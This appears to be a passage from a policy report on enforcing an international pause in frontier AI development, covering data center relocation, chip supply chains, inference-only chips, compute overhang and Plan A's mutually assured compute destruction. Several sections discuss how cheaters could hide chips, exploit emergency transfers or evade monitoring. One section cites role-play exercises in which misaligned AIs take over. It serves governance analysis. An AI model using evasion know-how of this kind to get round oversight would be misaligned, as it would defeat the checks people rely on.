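These waits overlap, so the longest one usually determines the date, and a small part can cause it. Insulating transformer parts from the German company Reinhausen take three to five years to arrive, and the rest of the high-voltage equipment has to wait for them. New factories won't help soon because expanding production takes two to three years. A transformer plant Hitachi Energy announced in September 2025 should open in 2028.

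Chinese manufacturers fill some of the gap. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say many critical transformer parts come from China. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that American data center companies also buy complete equipment there, sometimes through brokers, though few admit it. They think xAI probably uses transformers and circuit breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan. If the United States had to move clusters during a crisis with China, it could therefore lose a supplier just as demand rose. Keeping spare transformers in storage would reduce that risk.

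Shortages do not stop most serious projects. News reports in April 2026 claimed that half of the American data center capacity due that year faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that most of the projects in doubt had never ordered equipment or secured a grid connection. Their year-end forecast for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves had changed by only about 1% in six months.

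These companies avoid the worst waits by ordering long before construction starts and paying to hold their place in the queue. A prepayment of 10 to 15% is now standard for on-site power systems. A government or company that started looking for a site only after an alarming incident would join the back of the queue. Buying places beforehand is probably the most useful preparation for moving hardware, and the owner could use the equipment for ordinary expansion if no crisis came.

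A government could also order manufacturers to serve a relocated cluster first, for instance under the Defense Production Act. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn against directing supplies this way in normal times because the technology changes quickly. The case for doing so would be stronger in an emergency, but moving each transformer up the queue would delay another customer's order, perhaps a hospital's or a utility's.

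### Fast builds and slow ones

The fastest builders start with an existing building or generate their own power. xAI finished Colossus 1 in 122 days by converting a warehouse, and the site uses gas turbines with a capacity of about 460 megawatts. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, on-site power can speed up a project by a year or more, although the equipment takes one to two years to obtain in the United States. On-site power is most practical for sites of a few hundred megawatts, which would suit the 100,000-chip example but not the largest clusters.

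Permits matter as much as equipment. The Abilene developers got their first turbine permit within two weeks of applying and opened the first phase 13 to 16 months after starting, depending on how one counts. At New Carlisle, construction went ahead while officials were still reviewing the air permits, and nearly 500 megawatts were running within 18 months.

Inexperienced builders have more trouble keeping to a schedule. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver 50 megawatts to the cloud company Nebius in four months, using prefabricated parts. The shell went up quickly, but late deliveries and slow installation stretched the project to 10 or 11 months. Half of the chillers were still not in place almost three months after an executive said delivery was imminent. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider the 10 or 11 months very fast for the industry.

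A campus in New Mexico shows how plans for on-site power can fail. Oracle and the developer STACK planned two gas power plants, each with emissions just under 250 tons a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials found that each plant could far exceed that threshold. Oracle switched to fuel cells, but those also need gas, and the state refused to let the new pipeline cross public land. Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected 2029.

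A relocated training cluster could get a grid connection sooner by agreeing to switch off when the grid is busy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if these could reduce their demand 1% of the time. Training suits this arrangement better than inference because a training run loses little when it is paused.

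### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt site in the United States and found that starting a year late would cost $543 million, or about 5.5% of the site's lifetime value. A three-month delay would cost $178 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, less than a year's delay, so companies tend to choose the place where they can start soonest.

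At full capacity, such a site earns almost $200 million a month. A year's delay costs much less than a year of that income because the model treats most of it as postponed, and because owners usually receive the chips near the end of construction. Neither reason fully applies to an existing cluster, whose chips are already losing value. By the earlier estimate for idle hardware, leaving 100 megawatts unused would cost the owner about $1.1 billion a year. The estimates for delay and idling measure different things, but together they suggest that an owner should keep the chips running where they are until the new site is ready, though a war or a government order might make that impossible.

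The model assumes strong demand, with customers using the chips 70% of the time. If a coordinated pause lowered the price of inference, a delay would cost less.

### Redirecting planned capacity

Companies often move projects they haven't started building. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, large developers hold land in several places, and when local opposition grows, they increasingly withdraw before a vote and try a place with less opposition. They lose time and possibly their place in the queue for a grid connection, but they don't have to move any chips.

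The war in the Gulf had a similar effect on a much larger project. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometer site in Abu Dhabi. As of September 2026, it was likely to become a network of data centers across the country instead, with air defenses and some buildings underground, according to Reuters' sources in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). G42, which leads the project, said only that work was progressing as planned.

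The first phase, a 1-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE, is staying where it is, although it lies near an air base that hosts American troops and Iran's armed forces threatened it in a video in April. Construction had already begun, and builders are adding protection from air attack. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found that work on more than $100 billion of projects in the region had generally continued, though some developers' boards had become more cautious about further investment.

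War also changes which sites are worth choosing. In the Carnegie model, a UAE site is worth 3.5% more than an American one in peacetime. A short war that delays construction by six months and raises building and insurance costs would make it worth 1.7% less than the American site, and a one-year delay with higher costs would make it worth 7.8% less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call these estimates highly uncertain, and the estimates don't include the loss of a site to a direct hit. Skilled workers may also stay away, a G42 executive told Semafor in *UAE AI development faces bottlenecks, executives say*.

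A more scattered network is harder to destroy, but also harder to inspect, and its sites may be too far apart to train one model efficiently.

### Gathering scattered chips into monitored sites

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would move every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days, so that inspectors could watch a limited number of places. They note that international inspectors monitor over 700 declared nuclear facilities, whereas small AI clusters may number in the thousands.

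Large data centers could stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a modest burden because cloud customers already use chips remotely. If an owner refused, the US government could take the chips under eminent domain, its power to acquire private property for public use, but would have to pay for them.

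The treaty would set several conditions for the move:

- Each country registers the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of its chips, and updates the list every 90 days.
- An owner gives at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips, even within the country, and waits for approval. Inspectors may watch the transfer.
- Inspectors can get into every declared facility, for example by reaching it within 12 hours from an airport with international flights.
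- Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the receiving sites might need new capacity. The amount depends on how many chips are outside large data centers and would have to move, which nobody knows exactly. If 1% of the roughly 22 million H100 equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 had to move, those 220,000 would need around 220 megawatts. If 5% had to move, they would need more than a gigawatt. The 120-day deadline is about as long as xAI took to build Colossus 1, so a country that started from nothing would almost certainly miss it. Many older servers are also air-cooled and would not fit into halls designed for liquid-cooled racks.

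Storing the chips would be a cheaper way to meet the deadline. A guarded warehouse needs no cooling towers and hardly any power, and inspectors can easily check that crated chips are switched off. In exchange, owners could receive time on chips at a monitored site, and their own chips could return to use as space became available. This would work best during a pause that also reduced demand for chips, since otherwise there might be little time available at the monitored sites.

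Paperwork could be as much of an obstacle as electricity supply. If 5,000 small sites had to move their chips in 120 days, inspectors would have to approve more than 40 transfers a day on average, and a cheater could remove chips during any of them. Seals and custody records would help, as long as inspectors counted the chips before loading and after arrival.

Scher and colleagues allow an exception for emergency transfers, which owners may report as soon as practicable. Owners need this exception in situations like the one in the Gulf, where they can't wait 14 days while drones are hitting nearby buildings. But a government could use a real or invented threat as an excuse to move chips before inspectors arrived. Photographing serial numbers during loading and putting a tracker on each crate would make that harder, with very little delay to a genuine evacuation.

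## Could a pause be enforced through chip production?

Governments could probably stop the production of new training chips within months, because a handful of companies control the hardest steps. That would not end training soon, because tens of millions of H100 equivalents already exist. Unless somebody collects them, enough could survive for decades to support frontier runs. The most developed proposal would replace existing chips with ones that can only run approved models. By a rough calculation, this would take three to six years, and until then the pause would depend on the same inspections and network limits as any other pause.

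### Where the supply chain is narrow

To make an advanced AI processor, a fabrication plant, or fab, uses lithography machines to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A packaging plant then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

| Step | Who does it | Time to add capacity |
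|---|---|---|
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss, in Germany | No second supplier exists, and a new one would probably need many years |
| EUV machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | More than a year from order to delivery |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of them; Samsung and Intel are its main rivals | Years for a new fab |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the US | Years for a new plant |
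| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Years for a new plant |

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that there are so few suppliers that governments could halt production outright if tracking failed. Five governments have direct authority over the places where these companies are based.

ASML's difficulty in expanding suggests how long a newcomer would need. ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter, or about €240 million each (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). It wants to ship about 85 of its standard EUV machines in 2027 (Jacob, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, 2026). A further 30% increase planned for 2028 would bring that to about 110, but ASML still expects to fall short of demand. It broke ground on a new campus in September 2026 and will not finish the first phase until 2029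 (CNA, *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply*, 2026). A country starting without ASML's know-how or Zeiss's mirrors would take far longer.

How much a pause would harm other chip users depends on which stage of production governments restrict. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that the four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. A limit on packaging or HBM would therefore fall almost entirely on AI. Switching off EUV lithography machines would also stop the supply of processors for phones and computers. AI's share of processor production is likely to rise as its chips move to newer manufacturing processes.

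The campaign group PauseAI sees EUV machines as an existing way to enforce a pause. Its *Building the pause button* says the machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. These could be useful in an emergency, but they are a very blunt tool for a pause meant to let most of the economy carry on.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the idea to Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models well but are impractical for training. The pause would last perhaps ten years and require both the US and China to take part.

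Fithian and Holliday also wrote an article with the economist Barry Eichengreen, which Mint published in English. The Spanish version, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, describes how the old training-capable chips would be retired once production of the new ones had grown. Some could go to internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research that outsiders could examine.

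This plan is economically appealing because customers keep their AI services and chipmakers keep a product to sell. Most of the plans for governments rely on monitoring how chips are used, while this one aims to eventually ensure that most chips can't be used for anything forbidden.

### What an inference-only chip would lack

Holliday says in general terms that training needs certain operations, which the new chips would limit. The arithmetic of training shows which operations these could be.

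In each layer of a model, inference multiplies an input *x* by a table of weights *W* to get an output, *Wx*. Training does the same and then works backward from the error at the output, *g*. In the simplest case, it adds three calculations:

- *Wᵀg*, the error to pass back to the previous layer, where *Wᵀ* is the same table with its rows and columns swapped
- *gxᵀ*, which shows how the error depends on each weight
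- *W − ηgxᵀ*, the new weights, where *η* is a small step size

Removing an instruction or two would not reliably prevent this, because all three are ordinary multiplications and additions. An inference chip also needs a flexible multiplier for attention, the step in which a model compares different parts of a text, because both tables being multiplied change with every request. A programmer could probably adapt that circuit for training, though it might be slow. Lower numerical precision is not much of a barrier either, since major labs already use 8-bit numbers in training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

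A stronger approach is to make the weights impossible to change. Eichengreen and colleagues give the example of a chip with an approved model's design and weights built into its circuits. Such a chip has nowhere to store the updated weights that training would produce.

Chips with a model permanently built into them already exist for small models. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1 from Taalas, a Toronto startup, which encodes Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. One transistor stores four bits of a weight and does the multiplication. The chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws about 200 watts. It needs no high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging or liquid cooling.

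Frontier models would be much harder to hardwire. The HC1 uses 815 square millimeters of silicon, about as much as a single chip can have, so at the same density a trillion-parameter model would need 125 such chips. A newer manufacturing process would reduce that number, but long conversations also require a lot of working memory. Nobody has shown that a hardwired frontier model would be cheap to run.

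If permitted chips no longer needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enforcement would be easier because a treaty could ration HBM tightly instead of having inspectors judge every new chip design.

Model-specific chips have been unattractive because a better model soon replaces the one they contain. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to make them more attractive by slowing that replacement. However, owners couldn't change the model built into a chip, even if researchers later discovered a flaw in it. The HC1 supports adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behavior. Adapters could fix some flaws, but they would also let an owner alter an approved model, so regulators would have to approve the adapters too.

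A more flexible chip could load different models but accept only those with a regulator's digital signature. Holliday says the chips could be set up to run only approved models. Requiring signatures would make updates easy, but would rely on secret keys and tamper-resistant hardware in machines that a suspicious state can open.

### How long the old chips would last

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. The gap reflects an assumed three-month delay between sale and use. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that trend holds through 2026, the total sold will reach about 66 million by the end of the year.

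With the same three-month delay, around 17 million of these would be sold but not yet running, more than were in use worldwide a year earlier. If a halt covered only production, chips already in warehouses and on trucks would still increase the usable stock by about a third after the pause began.

Epoch AI estimates that a typical chip lasts three to six years. Since about 70% of the stock would be less than a year old, most of it could run until at least 2029. Owners might also keep chips longer if they couldn't buy better ones. The table shows how a stock of 66 million would shrink from wear alone. A 20% annual loss corresponds to an average life of about five years.

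| Chips lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Years until fewer than 250,000 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 million | 23 million | 53 |
| 20% | 22 million | 7 million | 25 |
| 30% | 11 million | 1.9 million | 16 |

The last column is roughly the size of the cluster behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fithian says Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips in Abilene, which is about 250,000 H100 equivalents if each chip counts as 2.5 H100s. Stopping production alone would therefore do very little to prevent another such run within the planned decade, and preventing one would require removing existing chips.

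How soon that could happen depends on how quickly replacements arrive. By the earlier estimate for verification features, changing a chip's design takes more than two years, so suppose inference-only chips start shipping two years into the pause. On the same trend, factories would have shipped about 46 million H100 equivalents in 2026. At that rate, the new chips could match the old stock's capacity in another 17 months, nearly three and a half years after the pause began.

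A slower case uses figures from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which imply total shipments of 4.5 million chips in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, 18 million a year, replacement would take 3.7 years and the whole process almost six. Specialized chips might shorten both timelines by serving more customers per unit of computing capacity, but trouble producing the first generation would lengthen them.

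Retiring chips without waiting for replacements would be faster but would reduce AI services. Retiring the newest and best-connected clusters first would make sense, since they are the most useful for training. Older, scattered chips could be retired last and used for inference until then.

### Finding the installed chips

Ownership of AI compute is concentrated enough to make much of a phase-out manageable. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100 equivalents in operation, so a phase-out limited to the companies that train frontier models would miss most of the stock.

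For the rest, Fithian points to paperwork, because chips are expensive and a business that hides $10 million of computers from the tax authorities loses a large deduction. This is a good argument for ordinary American companies, but it is much less convincing for smuggled chips or for a government that controls its own tax records. Eichengreen and colleagues themselves warn that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census.

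The rules would also have to define which chips count as training-capable. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis. A high-end gaming card can do roughly a third of an H100's 8-bit arithmetic, but it has little memory and slower links to other cards, so it is poorly suited to large training runs. Banning such cards would affect millions of people who have nothing to do with AI, but exempting them becomes riskier as training methods improve.

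### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Fithian's main reply to worries about cheating is that frontier training is too large to hide. He compares cheating to taking a museum's entire Renaissance collection rather than one painting. Eichengreen and colleagues likewise say that a cheater trying to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to pretend to be using them for something else.

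This argument is persuasive for a run as large as Astra's with today's methods. Five months on that cluster, at 40% of peak speed, would be about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some runs below 10²⁶, so a competent cheater might need less than a tenth of the computation Fithian has in mind.

The number of chips needed to train a given model would also shrink during the pause. Suppose a state withheld 0.5% of the stock, or 330,000 H100 equivalents, and lost 20% of them each year. After three years it would have about 169,000. If training efficiency still tripled every year, those chips could do the work of 4.6 million using the methods of three years earlier. Chip losses would offset better algorithms only if efficiency grew by no more than 25% a year. Current estimates are that it grows threefold to sixfold a year.

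Whether the pause could last a decade depends mostly on how quickly training efficiency improves, and Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that these gains affect its length. The gains would probably slow, since researchers test many improvements in large experiments that the pause would stop. But a fall from threefold to 1.25-fold is a lot to expect without limits on research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips can't stop someone from developing algorithms in a secret data center and using them there.

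Production controls still help. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which both sides obey the rules while their compute keeps growing. This growth shortens the time a secret project needs to reach the frozen frontier, until neither side can count on reacting in time. In the model, cooperation can be sustained for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half the assumed amount, but is impossible from the start if it costs twice as much. The hardwired pause removes this pressure by stopping the growth in training-capable chips, though it does not address the pressure from algorithms.

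### What inference chips could still contribute

Fixed-weight chips would make it harder for a cheater to split reinforcement learning between permitted and hidden hardware. The chips could generate attempts only from the original model, and each update to the model in training would make those attempts less relevant to it.

Fixed chips could still help train a different model. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* describes a cycle in which reasoning models generate training data for stronger base models, which developers then turn into better reasoning models. A fixed chip can supply the data for the first round of that cycle, and the HC1 suggests it could do so quickly and cheaply. Developers would then need training-capable chips to use the data, so the number of those chips they had hidden would remain the main limit.

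Capabilities could grow without any new training. *Beyond Training* lists techniques such as sampling many answers, reasoning at greater length and putting a model inside agent software. These can give a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP some frontier-level abilities, and a decade of building faster inference chips would make all of them cheaper to run. Holliday is right that inference-only chips would make recursive self-improvement through training new models infeasible, but agents running an approved model could still do AI research or break into computers. The choice of approved models therefore matters a great deal, because more copies of them would be running every year.

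The plan also assumes that developers can separate training from use. In *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*, Muppidi reports that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data center team, said the company's models are essentially in constant training. "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," he said. The old chips can easily switch between the two. Inference-only chips would build the separation into the hardware, and customers would give up models that keep learning.

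### China's own production

China is the most likely place for a second supply chain. Huawei shipped about 132,000 H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, less than 3% of the total in Voronoi's figures. Even this small share would matter during a pause, because a year at that rate yields around 530,000, enough for two clusters like the one Astra used. Tom's Hardware reported in *The Senate's new SAFE bill is set to curb access* (2025) that Chinese firms planned to make several times as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, though it doubted that they could.

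Fithian replies that China can build only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs foreign components, and that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. He and Holliday study only the case where both governments want a pause, provided each can verify that the other is complying. If China openly refused, Fithian thinks other countries could slow China down a lot but would find it much harder to stop China completely.

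The most obvious way to put pressure on China is through its trade with ASML. China can't buy the company's EUV machines but still accounts for about 20% of its revenue. An embargo on older machines, parts and servicing would put roughly €9 billion of ASML's annual sales at risk and give China a stronger reason to finish its own machines. An embargo therefore makes more sense as a penalty for leaving an agreement than as a way to force China into one.

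### Checking the factories

Inspectors would have to confirm how many chips a factory makes, where they go, and whether supposedly inference-only chips can train models. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that tracking new production is much easier than tracking chips already sold, as long as the supply chain stays concentrated.

Counting is the easier part. A standard 300-millimeter wafer holds around 60 chips the size of the HC1, so 1,000 diverted wafers would provide up to 60,000 chips, including faulty ones. Inspectors could compare the wafers entering a fab with the finished and scrapped chips leaving it. They could also count HBM stacks and packaging jobs, so a cheater would have to falsify records at several companies, often in different countries.

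A hidden function is harder to find because a modern chip has tens of billions of transistors. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed attacks from design through manufacturing and found no single technique that protects against them sufficiently. They recommend several overlapping checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips. Neutral inspectors could help where manufacturers are reluctant to reveal their methods.

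Inspectors might compare the approved design with the masks, the templates that the lithography machine prints from. They could then cut open randomly chosen finished chips and examine them under a microscope. Fixed-weight chips would be easier to check because a large training circuit would take up space that the approved design doesn't account for. Inspectors would still need access to some of the most closely guarded designs in industry.

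Secret chip factories are a smaller concern for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is infeasible to make frontier AI chips covertly because the plants are so large and complex. A less advanced plant might be enough if better algorithms made dangerous training possible on older chips, but they expect hidden data centers to become a problem first.

### Would the parties stay in?

Eichengreen and colleagues treat the pause as a repeated game to answer the objection that each side would be tempted to cheat. If others are likely to catch it, a country that cheats risks losing more when the agreement collapses than it gains today. They see the containment of nuclear weapons as a reason to try a pause. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws the opposite lesson. It notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it credits American power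 more than the treaty for the restraint of others.

Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons in more than half a century, which skeptics of a chip treaty can call a failure and supporters can call better than many people once feared. A chip treaty would have stronger physical controls, because a single company makes a machine that every advanced chip factory needs, and nuclear programs have no equivalent. But better algorithms could make a small stock of chips thousands of times more powerful, a problem that nuclear treaties never had to address.

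The companies whose models won approval would benefit most, and Eichengreen and colleagues warn that without regulation they could become privileged monopolists. Smaller competitors already make this complaint about much milder slowdowns. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, who estimates that its model is about six months behind the leaders, said a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Building models into chips would make that advantage last as long as the hardware. Governments could approve several companies' models, cap prices or require licensing, but they would need to decide before manufacturers committed to a design.

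### Dismantling the supply chain

Some participants in online discussions of the AI Futures Project's Plan A want governments to go further and destroy much of the existing GPU stock, the advanced fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment for building those machines. The teams that know how to make this hardware would disperse. Inspectors would then mainly have to watch for new fabs, which are much easier to find than a new algorithm or a few racks of chips.

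*We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026) argues that even perfect safety work at frontier companies would help for at most a couple of years, until openly available models match those companies' models. Stopping chip production would slow all developers, including those who ignore safety rules.

Dismantling the factories is very expensive for what it adds. If AI uses only about an eighth of advanced processor production, most of the lost output would have gone into other products. The hardwired pause avoids that loss by changing what the factories make.

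A small hidden stock of chips would also matter more afterward, because no monitored projects would be advancing to stay ahead of whoever used it. A covert project with 100,000 GPUs could spend a decade improving its algorithms and might be close to automating AI research while other governments were still negotiating how to restart.

The hardwired pause shares some of this weakness, because it would also freeze the monitored projects. But chip factories and engineers would keep working under it, so governments that discovered a covert project could return to making training-capable chips, perhaps within a year or two if they had kept a design ready. Rebuilding ASML, Zeiss's optics business and the fabs from nothing would take far longer, and a covert project that already had its chips could keep training in the meantime.

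## What happens if a pause breaks down?

If a pause of a few months broke down, the world would be much as it was before the pause. A pause of several years could leave it in more danger, because chip factories might keep running throughout, and a renewed race would then start with far more compute. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes letting the United States and China destroy each other's new data centers. That threat seems fairly credible in the first years of an agreement but becomes less so as AI takes over more of the economy, because a leader who carried it out would lose much of their own country's output in return. Some critics would rather stop building data centers and let software improve slowly.

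### Compute overhang

A compute overhang, also called "dry tinder", is unused capacity that builds up during a pause and would speed progress if the pause ended. Its size depends on how long the pause lasts and whether factories keep making chips. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's compute would grow about 1.8-fold during a six-month halt to frontier training. The hardwired pause, which stops the production of training chips, would create a much smaller overhang.

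The most detailed debate about overhang concerns Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, published on July 9, 2026. *AI 2040* presents itself as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), its authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance of happening. In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Axios' *First look* (2026), lead author Thomas Larsen says he wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

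Training stops for about six months in 2029 while inspectors install their equipment, then resumes at a controlled speed. From then on, companies improve their models mainly by using more chips. The authors prefer this to better algorithms because an operator can switch off a data center, but nobody can take back an algorithm once it has spread. The drawback is that relying on more chips creates a very large overhang.

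Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates to calculate how much compute growth would speed up an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of recursive self-improvement. Compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total, then more slowly by roughly another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold rise makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The growth by 2033 therefore makes it about 25 times faster (5 × 5), and the growth by 2040 makes it about 625 times faster (5⁴), which Forethought rounds to 600.

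Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave Lawfare a lower estimate in August. He guessed that ten times as much compute makes research about three times faster, and 100 times as much makes it ten times faster. The table applies both estimates to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Deal breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | At fivefold per tenfold rise | At Kokotajlo's lower estimate |
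|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times faster, about two weeks | 10 times faster, about five weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 600 times faster, about 14 hours | 100 times faster, under four days |

These figures assume hardware grows faster than it has lately. At 3.3-fold a year, compute would grow 36-fold in three years, and an explosion in 2033 would be 6 to 12 times faster. By the same calculation, the six-month halt would make an explosion only a third to a half faster. Overhang is therefore a serious objection to long pauses during which chip production continues, but a weak objection to pauses like those of 2026.

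Unused algorithms can accumulate during a pause too. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, and an international body, the Consortium, decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could start using all the forbidden ones at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips for a dangerous intelligence explosion would also grow every year, so the deal could fail in more places.

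How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a pause. If an ordinary race were 99% likely to end in human extinction, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But Forethought argues that the overhang could create a new danger if, without a pause, the risk of extinction was 10% and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion.

### How likely is a breakdown?

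The AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 7% a year. One Plan A author considers such a failure a bigger threat than a covert project overtaking the deal, which he gives a chance of around 20%.

Arms control gives some reason to take the estimate seriously. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander points to the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before being suspended in 2023 and expiring in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander concludes that the US and China should aim to get what they want from a deal within a decade or two.

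*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) reports that the US and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties over the past 20 years.

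None of this gives a failure rate for AI agreements, so the 50% figure remains a judgment. Nuclear treaties also leave more time to react when they fail than AI agreements would. Three years passed between the suspension of New START and its expiry, and neither side could have multiplied its arsenal in a few weeks.

A breakdown might start with something unrelated to AI. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives the example of a war over Taiwan, during which the two governments stop showing each other what their data centers are doing. Each then fears that the other is racing to superintelligence, and starts racing too.

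An election could have the same effect. The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises that begin with a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of them, the players cut the compute available for AI development but couldn't see how companies used the rest, and they made little progress on safety in several years. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Ten exercises are weak evidence, especially since the group that ran them also wrote the plan, but they illustrate how a pause can use up political support without making anyone much safer.

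### How mutually assured compute destruction would work

Plan A includes a fail-safe called mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement in which each side can destroy the other's data centers if the agreement breaks down. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan could go ahead without it but would be riskier. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Each country keeps a reserve stock of chips, sized to preserve the balance of computing power from before the deal.
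2. New chips go to new data centers that foreign inspectors can visit. The US builds its sites in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its sites in Canada, next to the US.
3. The chips need regular encrypted permission signals from the rival country and stop working if the signals stop.
4. If the deal collapses, each side stops sending signals and moves to seize the other's data centers.
5. The retreating owner destroys its own chips so that the rival can't use them.
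6. Both countries fall back on their reserve stocks.

Kokotajlo recommends using both the signals and the locations, which are separate ways to reach the same result. Politicians may distrust a technical switch that someone could hack or secretly disable. They can more easily believe that the US could not hold data centers in Mongolia against the Chinese army.

The sites are therefore deliberately close to the rival. If they were farther away, the two countries might go to war over them, or one side might defend its own and keep using them. Both might also decide that destroying the other's data centers wasn't worth the effort. An owner that can't defend a site has a strong reason to destroy the chips and leave, without a missile strike.

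Attacking data centers on a country's home soil would be much more dangerous. Many American data centers are in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and Kokotajlo thinks a Chinese missile attack there could easily lead to a world war. He wants destroying data centers to be an "off-ramp" from such a war.

The reserve stocks greatly affect the balance of power. According to Forethought, in 2040 the US would have 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%. The reserves would be split 80%, 8% and 12%, respectively. The US advantage over China would therefore go from less than two to one back to ten to one.

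If the reserves were no larger than the countries' stocks in 2030, they would make up about 0.01% of the world's compute after 10,000-fold growth, so destroying everything else would remove nearly all of the hardware overhang. Inspectors would have to check the reserves regularly, because a country that secretly doubled its reserve would have twice as much compute after a collapse. The reserve chips would also age. One author suggests adding things to the reserves that both sides would be glad to keep, such as chips with safer models permanently built in.

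For this threat to deter cheating, three things have to be true:

1. The rival notices a violation before it produces a decisive lead.
2. The rival can destroy the violator's compute before the violator defends it or gets away with the results.
3. The rival's leaders would rather destroy the compute, and lose their own, than let the violation continue. The violator also has to expect this.

### Would the rival notice in time?

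In 2033, by the estimates above, a rival would have two to five weeks to notice an intelligence explosion and stop it. By 2040 it might have less than a day. Forethought thinks that even a few days' delay could make a response too late, because the explosion might be over, or the violator might have copied its model weights and discoveries to a safe place.

Kokotajlo relies on a part of Plan A called total research transparency. Companies would publish real-time logs of everything their training data centers do, while keeping customers' conversations private. Rival companies, foreign governments and academics could read the logs. He contrasts this with monthly audits, which would leave a company free to do what it liked for a month between visits.

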